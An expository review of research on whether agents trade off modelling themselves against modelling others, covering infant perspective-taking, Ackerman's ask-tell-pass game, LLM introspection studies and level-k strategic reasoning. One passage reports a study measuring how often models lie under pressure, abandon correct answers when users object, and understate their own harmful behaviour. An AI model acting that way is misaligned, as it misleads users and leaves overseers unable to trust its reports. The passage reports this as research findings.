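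People seem to judge others' confidence much as they judge their own. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), participants watched an agent make perceptual decisions and estimated how confident it was. They thought it was more confident when it answered quickly and when it was right. An easier task raised their estimates when the agent was right and slightly lowered them when it was wrong, which is a well-known pattern in people's confidence in their own answers. This match could come from one procedure applied to both self and others, or from two separate procedures that had learned the same facts about decisions.

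The gambling results suggest that an agent can respond sensibly to its own uncertainty without modelling itself. Nicholson and colleagues think that easy decisions feel good and make people bolder, while difficult ones feel bad and make them cautious. A participant who follows these feelings will bet more on correct answers without representing how likely each answer is to be right. If so, participants would still bet cautiously after difficult decisions when a second task occupied their self-model.

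### Is it easier to follow another view without one of one's own?

Research on infants bears more directly on interference. In some experiments, infants under two seem to anticipate what a person with a false belief will do, although three-year-olds usually fail the Sally-Anne task. This would be surprising if infants had to suppress their own view of where the object is, since they are poor at suppressing anything. Southgate (2020) suggested in *Are infants altercentric?* that they have no competing view to suppress. On this hypothesis, young infants are altercentric, meaning they preferentially remember events as other people saw them, which doesn't require understanding beliefs. Between about 18 and 24 months, they develop a representation of themselves, and their own view starts to compete with other people's. They then make self-centred mistakes until, at around four, they can keep the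 two views apart.

Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023), in *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, distinguish altercentric bias from interference. An infant with this bias stores the other person's view instead of its own, so it has only one version of events to maintain, whereas an agent that suffers interference has stored both. In their study, eight-month-olds and another person saw an object in one place, then the infants saw it move while the other person was absent. The infants remembered the object better in the place where both had seen it. By 12 months the bias was receding.

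Yeung, Askitis and colleagues (2022), in *Emerging Self-Representation Presents a Challenge When Perspectives Conflict*, tested whether conflict between perspectives begins when infants develop a sense of self. They used the mirror test, in which an experimenter secretly puts a mark on an infant's nose. Infants passed if they touched the mark when they saw their reflection, or referred to themselves by name or with a word such as "me". The final sample was 50 infants of about 18 months, half of whom passed.

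The infants watched an animated character see a ball go into one of two boxes. A curtain then hid the character while the ball jumped either into the other box or out of the scene. The character has a false belief in both cases, but the conflict should be stronger when the ball is in the other box. When the curtain reopened, lights and a sound prompted the infants to anticipate where the character would reach. Yeung and colleagues measured the infants' pupils, which widen with mental effort, and recorded where they looked.

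They had predicted that infants who recognised themselves would show more conflict, particularly when the ball stayed in the scene, and would anticipate the character's action less well. The results were mixed:

- When the ball stayed in the scene, the pupils of infants who recognised themselves were wider for about 1.2 seconds of the anticipation period. There was no significant difference when it left.
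- The gap between the groups did not itself differ significantly between the two situations, so the study does not show that a stronger conflict made it larger.
- When the researchers averaged pupil size over each of the three periods they had chosen in advance, the groups did not differ at all. The brief difference came from a moment-by-moment analysis, which they had also planned in advance.
- Neither group anticipated the action correctly. With the ball in the other box, infants who failed the mirror test looked first at the box the character should have chosen in only 36% of trials, and those who passed did so in 45%. Guessing would give 50%.

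The last result is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis, because infants with no view of their own to suppress should have found the task easy. Yeung and colleagues suggest that these infants may have reacted to the lights instead of making a prediction. In an unplanned analysis, infants who recognised themselves took longer to look at a box (879 milliseconds compared with 653), which could mean that they were trying to resolve a conflict. But wider pupils and slower looks can also mean that they were trying harder to predict the action, or found the events more surprising. In *The influence of the self-perspective in infant theory of mind*, a preliminary report on 32 infants, those who recognised themselves anticipated more accurately, again contrary to the hypothesis.

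Later studies also support the idea that what infants remember changes. Grosse Wiesmann, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy*, assigned some objects to 18-month-olds and some to another agent. Infants who recognised themselves in a mirror remembered their own objects better, while the rest remembered the other agent's better. In *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months* (2025), nine-month-olds made a memory error like the one Manea and colleagues had found. Eighteen-month-olds remembered where the object really was, although this too appeared only in a moment-by-moment analysis of pupil size. Comparing ages cannot show that a sense of self caused the change, because much else develops between nine and 18 months.

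*How does the developing mind construct a self?* (Southgate, 2026) also cites a 2024 study of infants' brain activity that found signs of conflict only in infants who recognised themselves. Members of the pupil study's team conducted this study as a follow-up, so it adds a different kind of evidence but is not an independent replication.

Wolf (2024), in *Self-Other Perspectives and the Development of Perspective Understanding*, objects to the altercentric hypothesis. If infants began with only other people's views, their performance should start high, drop as the self develops and recover later. Wolf finds no such pattern in the existing studies. Several of the early successes have failed to replicate, and some replications worked only with older children. The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain an experiment in which three-year-olds looked towards the right place but gave the wrong answer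 when asked. If a child's own view dominates at that age, it should interfere with both responses. Wolf proposes that infants can represent both views and that the situation determines which one they use.

The mirror test may also be a poor way to separate infants who have a self from those who don't. According to Southgate, about half of infants in Western cultures pass it by 18 months, while infants in several non-Western cultures pass later. *Thinking of Oneself as Someone* (2026) argues that self-representation develops gradually. By 9 to 12 months, infants can distinguish their own attention from someone else's. If self-representation does develop gradually, the infants who failed the mirror test had a partial self-model, and the study compared weaker self-models with stronger ones.

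Yeung and colleagues' results therefore tentatively support interference. They are not good evidence that the infants ran short of processing capacity, because the study did not vary how much else the infants had to do. The two groups did equally well on a separate test of self-control, so a general difference in self-control is unlikely to explain the pupil result.

### What changes in an artificial agent?

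A programmer can give an artificial agent a second working memory to test whether it helps the agent model itself and others at once, which people cannot do with their own minds. The agent could run its self-model and its models of others in separate networks on separate chips, so that neither slows the other down. The programmer would still have to divide a budget between them, but modelling a demanding opponent would no longer make the agent worse at judging its own knowledge during a game.

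An agent can also use less of one resource by using more of another. Self Other-Modelling saves memory by reusing the agent's own policy, but each run of that policy takes time. Suppose each run takes 5 milliseconds and the agent has to act within 30. It needs one run to choose its action, which leaves at most five to improve its guess about the other agent's goal. A separate network trained to recognise goals might infer the goal in a single run, which would leave more processor time for choosing actions, but it would need its own memory and training.

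Whether an agent's own beliefs interfere with its model of someone else's depends on how it stores them. A conventional program can record "the marble is in the box" and "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" as separate entries, each labelled with the person whose view it is, so reading one does not change the other. A neural network does not guarantee this separation. Its training determines where it stores each view, and the two may overlap enough for a strong representation of the marble's actual location to distort its prediction of what Sally will do.

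Self-knowledge may also start differently in programs than in people. Carruthers holds that people have to interpret themselves, and infants seem to need well over a year to form a concept of themselves. A program with access to its own code can predict its next move by running that code, without inferring it from past behaviour. This gives it an accurate model of what it will do, but not necessarily of what it knows or how likely it is to be right. For example, a game-playing network might predict its own move perfectly and still have no estimate of whether the move is good.

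Language models use the same weights to answer questions about themselves and about others, which is compatible with all three relations. The experiments on people and infants cannot show which of these relations occur in language models, so researchers have to test the models directly.

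## Do language models trade one off against the other?

Experiments so far do not show that language models trade off modelling themselves against modelling others. Ackerman's 2026 study used the text game in which a player can ask, tell or pass, and found that several recent models could judge what a teammate knew but not what they themselves knew. Competition for a limited resource could produce that result, but so could other things. Ackerman did not test whether making one kind of modelling more difficult made the other worse.

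### What the game found

Ackerman tested 28 models and ten people. In one story, the player is in a room with a teammate, B, and two opponents, C and D. C puts an apple in a box, the player leaves, and some time passes. The player will have to say what is in the box. Anyone still inside could have moved the apple, so Ackerman counts asking B as the right action. When GPT-5 acted in a single forward pass, it chose to pass instead of asking B. With a reasoning trace, it worked out that the others could have moved things, and it asked B.

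The stories fall into four conditions:

| Condition | What the player has to work out | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Is my own information up to date? | Pass if it is, ask the teammate if not |
| Teammate's knowledge | Does my teammate know what is there, or have a false belief? | Pass if the teammate knows, tell if not |
| True or false belief | My teammate is outside. Is their belief still correct? | Pass if it is, tell if not |
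| Teammate or opponent | Whose side is the person answering on? | Help a teammate; pass or lie if it is an opponent |

Without reasoning traces, most models from before mid-2025 did badly. Several newer ones matched the human participants at judging a teammate's knowledge, but every model stayed near chance at judging its own. Reasoning traces made the models much better at modelling others, and the best models then reached human level on self-knowledge too.

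The models might have failed because they misunderstood the rules or could not turn what they knew into a good move. To check, Ackerman gave seven of the more capable models, still without traces, a list of what every player knew or believed instead of each story.

| Condition | Correct with the story | Correct with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% |
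| True or false belief | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Teammate or opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% |

With the list, six of the seven models got every self-knowledge question right, while DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 60% to 43.3%. Most of these models could therefore choose well once they had the facts. Seven weaker models gained little from the list, so choosing the right action is a separate skill.

In another control, Ackerman used the same stories but asked the models questions instead of asking them to act. Six models were right 95.0% of the time about whether the teammate knew for certain what was in the container, and 99.7% of the time about what a teammate with a false belief thought was there. The models were right only 61.5% of the time about whether they themselves knew for certain what was in it. So the difficulty with self-knowledge appears even when the models don't have to choose an action.

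### Is it a failure to model oneself?

The self-knowledge condition differs from the others both in whose knowledge it tests and in what the story mentions. When a teammate has a false belief, the story describes the change that the teammate missed. When the player is outside, the story mentions no change, because the player could not have seen one. The model has to infer that it may have missed a change, but readers often assume that a story would mention anything important. DeepSeek-R1 made this assumption in a trace that Ackerman reprints. It raised the possibility that an opponent might have moved a brick, reasoned that the story would have mentioned it, and passed.

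The list may have helped partly by removing this assumption. It gave the player the container's contents as they were when the player left, followed by a statement that things can happen while the player is out of the room.

Research on how models solve false-belief tasks suggests why it might matter that the story doesn't say what happens after the player leaves. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) focuses mainly on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that draw on earlier parts of a text, tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world, for outdated photographs as well as for beliefs. Such a mechanism can detect a difference when a story says that a ball has replaced the apple, but has no difference to detect when the story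 stops as the player leaves. Nobody has examined whether the models in Ackerman's game work this way.

A simple test would tell the same incomplete story about a character called Ana and ask what she should do. If a model still chose to pass, it would have trouble with unseen changes in general. If it told Ana to ask her teammate but passed when the story said "you", it would have trouble only when the story is about itself.

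The scoring is also questionable. Suppose the player thinks the apple is still in the box with probability *q*. Passing and answering "apple" earns *q* points on average, while asking a truthful teammate earns 0.5 after the half-point penalty. Asking is better only if *q* is below one half, so a player who is unsure but thinks the apple has probably stayed put should pass. The scoring cannot explain the whole result, because the models also did badly when Ackerman asked whether they knew for certain, with no points involved.

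The good results on teammates may also overstate what the models represent. In the teammate's-knowledge condition, a teammate who knows the answer has stayed in the room and one with a false belief has left. A player can therefore succeed by telling the teammate whenever they are outside. This rule is close to the factive mindreading that Quillien and Taylor-Davies described, which tracks whether someone knows but not what they believe. It fails in the true-or-false condition, where the teammate is always outside. GPT-5.2 scored 98.3% there without a trace, but the other six models scored between 53% and 63%.

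An equally simple rule, "ask if you have left the room", would have worked for self-knowledge, but the models did not use it. The gap between modelling oneself and modelling others is therefore real in this game, though its cause may be narrower than a general inability to model oneself. The gap may also have closed since the study, whose newest models date from early 2026. Ackerman recommends testing later models as they appear.

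### What the load result means

Ackerman also varied how much the models had to track. Some stories added changes in what characters knew or believed, as people came and went while objects moved, and others added events without such changes. Models that could do the teammate tasks in a single forward pass got worse with more changes of knowledge or belief, but not with more events alone. On tasks about a teammate's knowledge, 22 models without traces averaged 68.1% on the ordinary stories and 70.2% on those with extra events.

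So the length of the story was not the problem. Ackerman suggests that the models hold mental states in something like a limited working memory. Models with reasoning traces showed the same effect when they modelled others, but not when they modelled themselves. They may not have needed to follow their own mental state through the story, perhaps because they could check at the end whether they had left the room.

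Performance can be limited by interference between items rather than a shortage of space. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gave models a standard memory test in which they see a series of letters and say whether the current one matches the letter *N* places back. On most of the matches that the models missed, their attention heads attended to the correct letter, but the identities of nearby letters corrupted the answer. Sharpening the models' attention barely helped, while suppressing the identities of the other letters improved performance in nearly every case. Extra changes of belief might hurt performance in the same way, by making a model confuse Sally's current belief with her earlier one or with Anne's.

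Neither explanation implies a trade-off between self and other. Ackerman increased the number of mental states to track and measured how well models handled those same states. The gap between the two kinds of knowledge is not evidence of a trade-off either, because a model can be worse at one for reasons unrelated to the other. Across models, self-knowledge scores did not correlate with scores in any other condition, but this does not rule out a trade-off within each model. A model with more capacity could do both tasks better than one with less and still have to divide that capacity between them.

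### How well do models know themselves?

Modelling others can crowd out a language model's self-model only if it has one. Ackerman's earlier study, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), looked for signs of a self-model using an approach borrowed from research on animals. It checked whether models acted on their confidence, rather than asking them how confident they were.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. It has already seen how often the teammate was right on similar questions. Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of being right on each of half the questions and a 30% chance on each of the rest, while Ben has a 60% chance on every question. Alone, each would average 60%. If Ana answers the questions she is good at and delegates the rest, the team averages 75%. To do this, she needs to know how good Ben is and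 recognise which questions are difficult for her.

Nearly all the models delegated more often to a better teammate. Many also tended to delegate questions they had got wrong in an earlier test, but the relationship was weak. After Ackerman allowed for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's length and subject, the correlation was no higher than 0.3 for any of the 17 model configurations. It reached almost 0.5 when Ackerman instead measured how evenly a model had spread its probability over the possible answers, which is a more direct sign of uncertainty. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate did better together than either did alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

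A model with good self-knowledge can still delegate poorly. Some models hardly ever deferred, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were especially likely to answer questions themselves. Training may have given them a habit of answering that overrides any information they have about their own confidence.

Ackerman also used a Second Chance Game, in which a model is given a question it has answered before and told that its answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. On both question sets that allowed a full analysis, none of the other strategies Ackerman considered, such as guessing at random, could explain the changes made by GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

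GPT-4o Mini did very badly at modelling others in the 2026 study. When Ackerman asked it what a teammate with a false belief thought was in a container, it was right only 16% of the time and otherwise named the actual contents. Yet it could apparently predict its own answers to some extent. The newer models in the asking-and-telling game showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the two abilities are at least partly separate, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

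### Do they predict themselves better than others can?

If a model has information about itself that outsiders lack, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second character of their reply to a given prompt. They also trained other models on the same facts about that behaviour. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. The advantage disappeared when the behaviour involved long outputs, and the training did not clearly help a model coordinate with copies of itself.

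Critics asked whether this showed self-knowledge or only similarity. A Llama model resembles itself more than GPT-4o does, so its guesses may fit better even if it has no access to its own internal states. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using 21 open models. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English, then compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to those sentences. Some of the models differed from each other only in the random numbers used to start their training. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, so this is not a direct repeat of the earlier experiment.

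Later results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by models from other families, including stronger ones. But models from other families are less similar to it, so the same objection applies. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models, each with about eight billion parameters, on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

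*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter standard, under which self-reports count as introspection only if they are more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same computation or less. A model's prediction of the second character of its own reply would be hard to count as introspection under that standard, because an outsider with access to the model can run it and read the character.

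In the broadest recent test, *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, including how often they gave up a correct answer when a user objected and how often they lied under pressure. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are newer than those in Ackerman's game.

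| Who answered, and about whom | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |

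Asking models about themselves predicted their behaviour no better than asking them about AI agents in general. Models also reported less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent. The larger models predicted AI behaviour better but were no better at identifying what was distinctive about their own, even though the models behaved quite differently from one another in some of the evaluations.

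Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave rather than a self-model. This resembles Carruthers's view that people understand themselves by applying their theory of mind to themselves. If Blandfort and Pawar's conclusion is right, a model that predicts its own habits is already using its model of others, and there may be no separate self-model to compete with it. But a model could be bad at predicting its habits across hundreds of situations and still notice, during a game, that it has left the room.

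### Can learning a self-model help with modelling others?

In much smaller networks, researchers have added a self-model on purpose and looked at what changed. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or film reviews while also predicting some of their own activations. Training minimised a combined error:

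total error = *w*₁ × classification error + *w*₂ × self-prediction error

A larger *w*₂ makes self-prediction more important. The network can reduce its self-prediction error by predicting its activations better or, since they are not fixed, by making them easier to predict. The networks became simpler by two measures, one of which estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses. In most cases, their classification accuracy hardly changed.

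When networks had to recognise handwritten digits with a heavy weight on self-prediction, those with 64 or 128 units in their hidden layer failed to learn the digits properly, while those with 256 or 512 succeeded. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a self-model can take resources from another task. However, that task was recognising digits, not modelling others, and the competition took place during training rather than while the network was running.

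A simpler network should also be easier for others to predict. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) tested this with networks that classified photographs. These networks used attention, a set of numbers that determine how much each part of the image affects the result. Some also had an attention schema, a part that learned to predict the network's own attention and helped to adjust it. Other networks then had to distinguish real records of a network's attention from scrambled ones, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

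| Network whose attention is judged | Judge without a schema | Judge with a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Without a schema | 52.8% | 54.6% |
| With a schema | 70.6% | 80.9% |

Networks with a schema judged other networks better, by about ten points when the other network also had a schema and by about two when it did not. Having a schema had a much larger effect on how easily others could judge the network. Schemas did not improve performance on the photographs, so they were not simply making the networks more capable.

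The schema also switched off some attention scores, leaving a sparser pattern. Scrambling may be easier to detect in a sparse pattern, whether or not the network has learned to predict itself. A network that switched off scores without predicting them would be a useful comparison.

Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks colour in a picture together. The networks earned points for newly coloured pixels and lost points when both chose the same pixel on the same turn. Neither could see the other's choice in advance. The average reward was 2.04 for pairs in which both networks had schemas, 1.91 for mixed pairs and 1.76 for pairs without schemas. In mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more pixels, which suggests that it could predict its partner better than its partner could predict it. Being predictable helps a network in a shared task but would probably hurt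 it against an opponent.

In these results, learning to model oneself made modelling others somewhat easier, which looks more like reuse than a trade-off. The two could still compete later, since an agent might build both models more efficiently from shared parts yet be unable to run them well at the same time.

### What would show a trade-off?

The Delegate Game could be adapted to test for this trade-off, because it already requires a model to judge both itself and a teammate. In an easy version, the teammate would be right 60% of the time on every subject. In harder versions, the teammate would be good at some subjects and bad at others, or would improve during the game. Researchers could see whether the model's decisions still followed its own confidence as the teammate became harder to model. They should also make it harder for the model to judge its own accuracy, and check whether the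 model became worse at predicting the teammate.

They would need a control task that is just as demanding but involves no minds, such as learning how rainfall varies between cities. The possible outcomes would mean different things:

| What happens to self-knowledge | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| It falls with a harder teammate, but not with harder rainfall records | The two kinds of modelling compete for something specific to agents |
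| It falls about equally with both | They compete for general capacity |
| It falls with neither | They do not compete at these levels of difficulty |

The self-knowledge condition in Ackerman's later game would not work as the measure for models without a reasoning trace, because they already score near chance and have almost no room to get worse. A trace solves that problem but lets the model write down who knows what, so researchers would have to limit the trace's length.

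Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, show how careful such an experiment has to be. They measured how many identical items a model could count, then had it count while doing a second task, set at 60% of the most it could handle when doing only that task. Control tasks of the same length hardly affected counting. Following a chain of references cut Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity to 67% of its usual level. Another task seemed to reduce capacity by 28% and 36% in single runs on two models, but the effect disappeared when the researchers ran it five times.

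Researchers need to score both tasks, because a model may keep up its performance on one by neglecting the other. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to count while applying a rule to a grid, it counted almost as well as usual but got the grid right only 65% of the time. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), models sometimes failed to follow formatting instructions while answering questions, and the same instructions lowered their accuracy on a general-knowledge test by 6 to 10 percentage points.

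Dai and Fan point out that even a clear drop in performance would not prove that the tasks share a resource, since one may interfere with the other. The kind of mistake could help distinguish these explanations. A model that runs short of capacity should misjudge its own knowledge about equally often whatever its teammate knows, whereas one that confuses its teammate's view with its own should wrongly claim to know the answer mainly when its teammate knows it.

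## How deeply do language-model agents reason about their opponents?

Recent language models can reason roughly ten levels deep if someone tells them how deeply their opponent reasons. They are much worse at inferring that depth from the opponent's play. When nobody specifies a depth, most models reason only two to four levels deep against people, which is reasonable because people rarely reason deeply. The evidence comes mainly from games, which researchers turned to after a dispute over tests based on stories.

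### What story tests miss

Kosinski (2024) gave language models false-belief stories similar to the Sally-Anne task. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-old children (recounted in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026). Strachan and colleagues (2024) also found that GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on several tests, including false belief. However, Ullman (2023) showed that small changes to such stories could make models fail. In one changed story, the container was transparent, so the character could see what was inside, but the model still expected her to believe the misleading label.

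Later tests measured whether models use what they know about a character's beliefs. For *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. They asked models whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 93.0% of the questions about awareness, but 40.6% of those about behaviour and 22.3% of those about reasonableness. GPT-5 and several other strong models scored above 95% on awareness and at least 30% lower on behaviour. OpenAI's o1-preview did best on behaviour, at 84.1%.

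On the behaviour questions, many models scored below the 50% that guessing would give. They tended to predict what Mary would do if she knew about the mould, which resembles the mistake of a child who expects Sally to look in the box. The awareness scores may overstate the models' ability, because the main character is unaware in every story and a model that always answered "no" would get full marks.

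Riemer and colleagues, in *Position* (2024), distinguish literal theory of mind (answering questions about another agent correctly) from functional theory of mind (acting well with that agent). They had language models play simple games with very simple partners, and found that models could be good at either kind and poor at the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls this the knowing-doing gap. Hu and colleagues' distinction between the right answer and the right computation applies to both kinds, since a model can also act well by following a memorised rule.

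### Playing at a depth someone else has set

Games make a model act on a conjecture about its opponent. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, separated this into forming the conjecture, working out what follows from it, and choosing an action. They tested OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Qwen 3 32B and Mistral Small 3.2 in three games:

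- In a beauty contest, 11 players each picked a number from 1,250 to 8,761, and the number closest to 90% of the average won.
- In the money request game, two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more.
- In a matrix game with no story, two players each pick one of six options, and a table gives the payoffs. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli devised it to rule out answers learned from published games.

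In the matrix game, the best options for players at levels 1 to 6 are C, B, D, E, F and A respectively, so a player who miscounts the levels will choose wrongly.

The researchers first told each model how deeply its opponent reasoned. Most models could then find the best response at fairly deep levels, and reasoning models clearly did better than the others. The most common problem in the beauty contest was arithmetic. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the ideal number, and widening this to 10% often improved the scores substantially. Many of these errors wouldn't have lost the game, because if the ten other players all pick the same number, any number between about 76% and 100% of it wins.

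Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested depths from one to ten with newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They wanted games in which every depth leads to a different action. In many games, including the milk example, some depths lead to the same action.

One game has five players in a ring, who each ask for 1 to 20 points. A player gets a bonus of 10 points for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, and a bonus of 3 points for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. A level-0 player asks for 20, and players at levels 1 to 9 ask for 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Because the numbers go up as well as down, a model cannot find the answer by subtracting the same amount at each step.

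When Zhang and Sarkar described the opponent's level, three of the models chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, but was within one level of the right depth at least 91% of the time. Its written steps showed that it calculated each best response correctly and then stopped one step too soon.

### Is stopping early a limit or a guess?

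Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli let eight language models choose how deeply to reason in the beauty contest, telling them only that the other players were human. Six of them most often stopped at level 3 or 4. Mistral Small usually stopped at level 1, and o3-mini went to level 9.

Alaoui and Penta noted that a person's shallow choice can reflect either a limit on their reasoning or a guess that their opponent won't reason far. For these models, the evidence mostly points to a guess about the opponent. Many of them had found best responses at greater depths when told to, and some worked out a deeper answer but chose a shallower one. In one trace, Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated the level-4 number, 3,285, but chose the level-3 number, 3,650, because it predicted that most players would stop between levels 1 and 3. In 37% of its trials with extended thinking, it took more reasoning steps than its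 final answer needed.

The models also changed their depth of reasoning when the researchers changed the opponent in the two-thirds version of the beauty contest. The table shows the level each model chose most often. "Limit" means that the model chose the equilibrium of 0.

| Model | Against people | Against language models | Against experts | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | Limit | Limit | Limit |
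| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 2 | 4 | Limit | Limit |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 3 | Limit | Limit |
| o3-mini | 2 | Limit | Limit | Limit |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 4 | 4 | Limit |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4 | Limit | Limit | Limit |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | Limit | Limit | Limit |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | Limit | 5 | Limit |

Level 2 is a good choice against people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that people's first guesses in this game cluster around 37. If that is the average, the target is about 24.7, and the level-2 choice of 22.2 is closer to it than any other level's choice.

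Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also found that the number of tokens a model wrote did not predict how accurately it chose best responses. If the models had been running out of room to reason, those that wrote more should have done better. But this finding comes from comparing different models, which may need different amounts of text for the same calculation. A more direct test would limit the length of one model's reasoning trace and see whether the model reasoned less deeply.

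The results against experts and copies are weaker evidence of deep reasoning. Zero is the textbook answer to the beauty contest, so a model can give it without working through any levels. The prompt also explained the levels and asked the model to use them. The experiment therefore shows that models adjust their depth to the opponent, but not that they would think in levels unprompted.

In Zhang and Sarkar's experiment, Sonnet 4.6 had correct information about how deeply its opponent reasoned, so its mistakes need a different explanation. A model running out of capacity should fall further behind as the required depth grows, but Sonnet 4.6 stayed about one level short from level 5 onwards. It may have confused playing at the opponent's level with playing one level above it. Gemma 4 began to fail at levels 9 and 10, which looks more like a capacity limit.

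### Does a model recognise an opponent like itself?

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, ran the two-thirds game with 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, released up to October 2025. Each model played against humans, "other AI models" and "AI models like you", 50 times each. Twenty-one of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guessed lower against AI than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Older models often guessed the same number whoever the opponent was. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median guess was 50 against all three, and Claude 3 Haiku's was 33.

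A general belief that AI systems play rationally would explain most of this result, which Kim interprets as self-awareness. Replacing "humans" with "other AI models" lowered the average guess by about 14 points, while adding "like you" lowered it by less than 2 more. Those words may simply have made perfect play seem more likely. Blandfort and Pawar's results also suggest that a model's apparent knowledge of itself can be a general theory of AI assistants.

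The models slightly overestimated one another. These 21 models guessed 5.4 on average against other AI models, so the target would have been about 3.6 if they had played each other, and a guess of 3 would have beaten a guess of 0.

### What replaces recursion in harder games?

In the money request game, reasoning more deeply never leads to a final answer. A level-0 player asks for 20 shekels, a level-1 player for 19, and so on down to 11 at level 9. Nobody can undercut a request for 11, so the best response to it is 20, and the cycle starts again.

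The game does have an equilibrium, in which players choose at random between 15 and 20. A player who asks for 19 receives 19 plus a bonus of 20 if the other player asks for 20. Asking for 20 always pays 20, so the two choices are equally good if the other player asks for 20 with probability 1/20, or 5%. The same calculation for the other requests gives these probabilities:

| Request | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
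|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that no model kept repeating the cycle. Some switched to equilibrium reasoning, especially against an expert, and picked a number between 15 and 20. Others used a simple rule, such as choosing the lowest or highest number available. The equilibrium requires randomising, but the models kept choosing the same one or two numbers, even when the researchers raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random. In one trace, o3-mini worked out that every number from 15 to 20 was equally good and then chose 15 because it was the lowest.

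That choice costs nothing in a single game against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. But if Ana always asks for 15, Ben can learn to ask for 14 and receive 34 shekels, while she gets only 15. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested this weakness in matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Models followed prescribed probabilities much better with an external source of random numbers, but an opponent that looked for patterns could still exploit most of them. Copies of one model may share patterns, so an opponent could learn them from one copy and use them against another.

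A model may also have a habit that looks like strategic reasoning. Pechon-Elkins and Chun studied bluffing in seven models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each player received a secret number from 1 to 6 and claimed to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earned points, but a player lost points if the opponent challenged a bluff.

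The first version of the study reported that the models' bluffing approached an equilibrium rate of 34%. It also fitted a quantal response model, in which players favour better actions following a softmax rule like the one in inverse planning. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later found serious errors and published a correction. A limit of 1,024 tokens had cut off some models before they answered, and the software had recorded a fixed move instead. This happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 moves. The equilibrium rate was also wrong, because in the game the models actually played, a player with a number of 3 or less should bluff two-thirds of the time.

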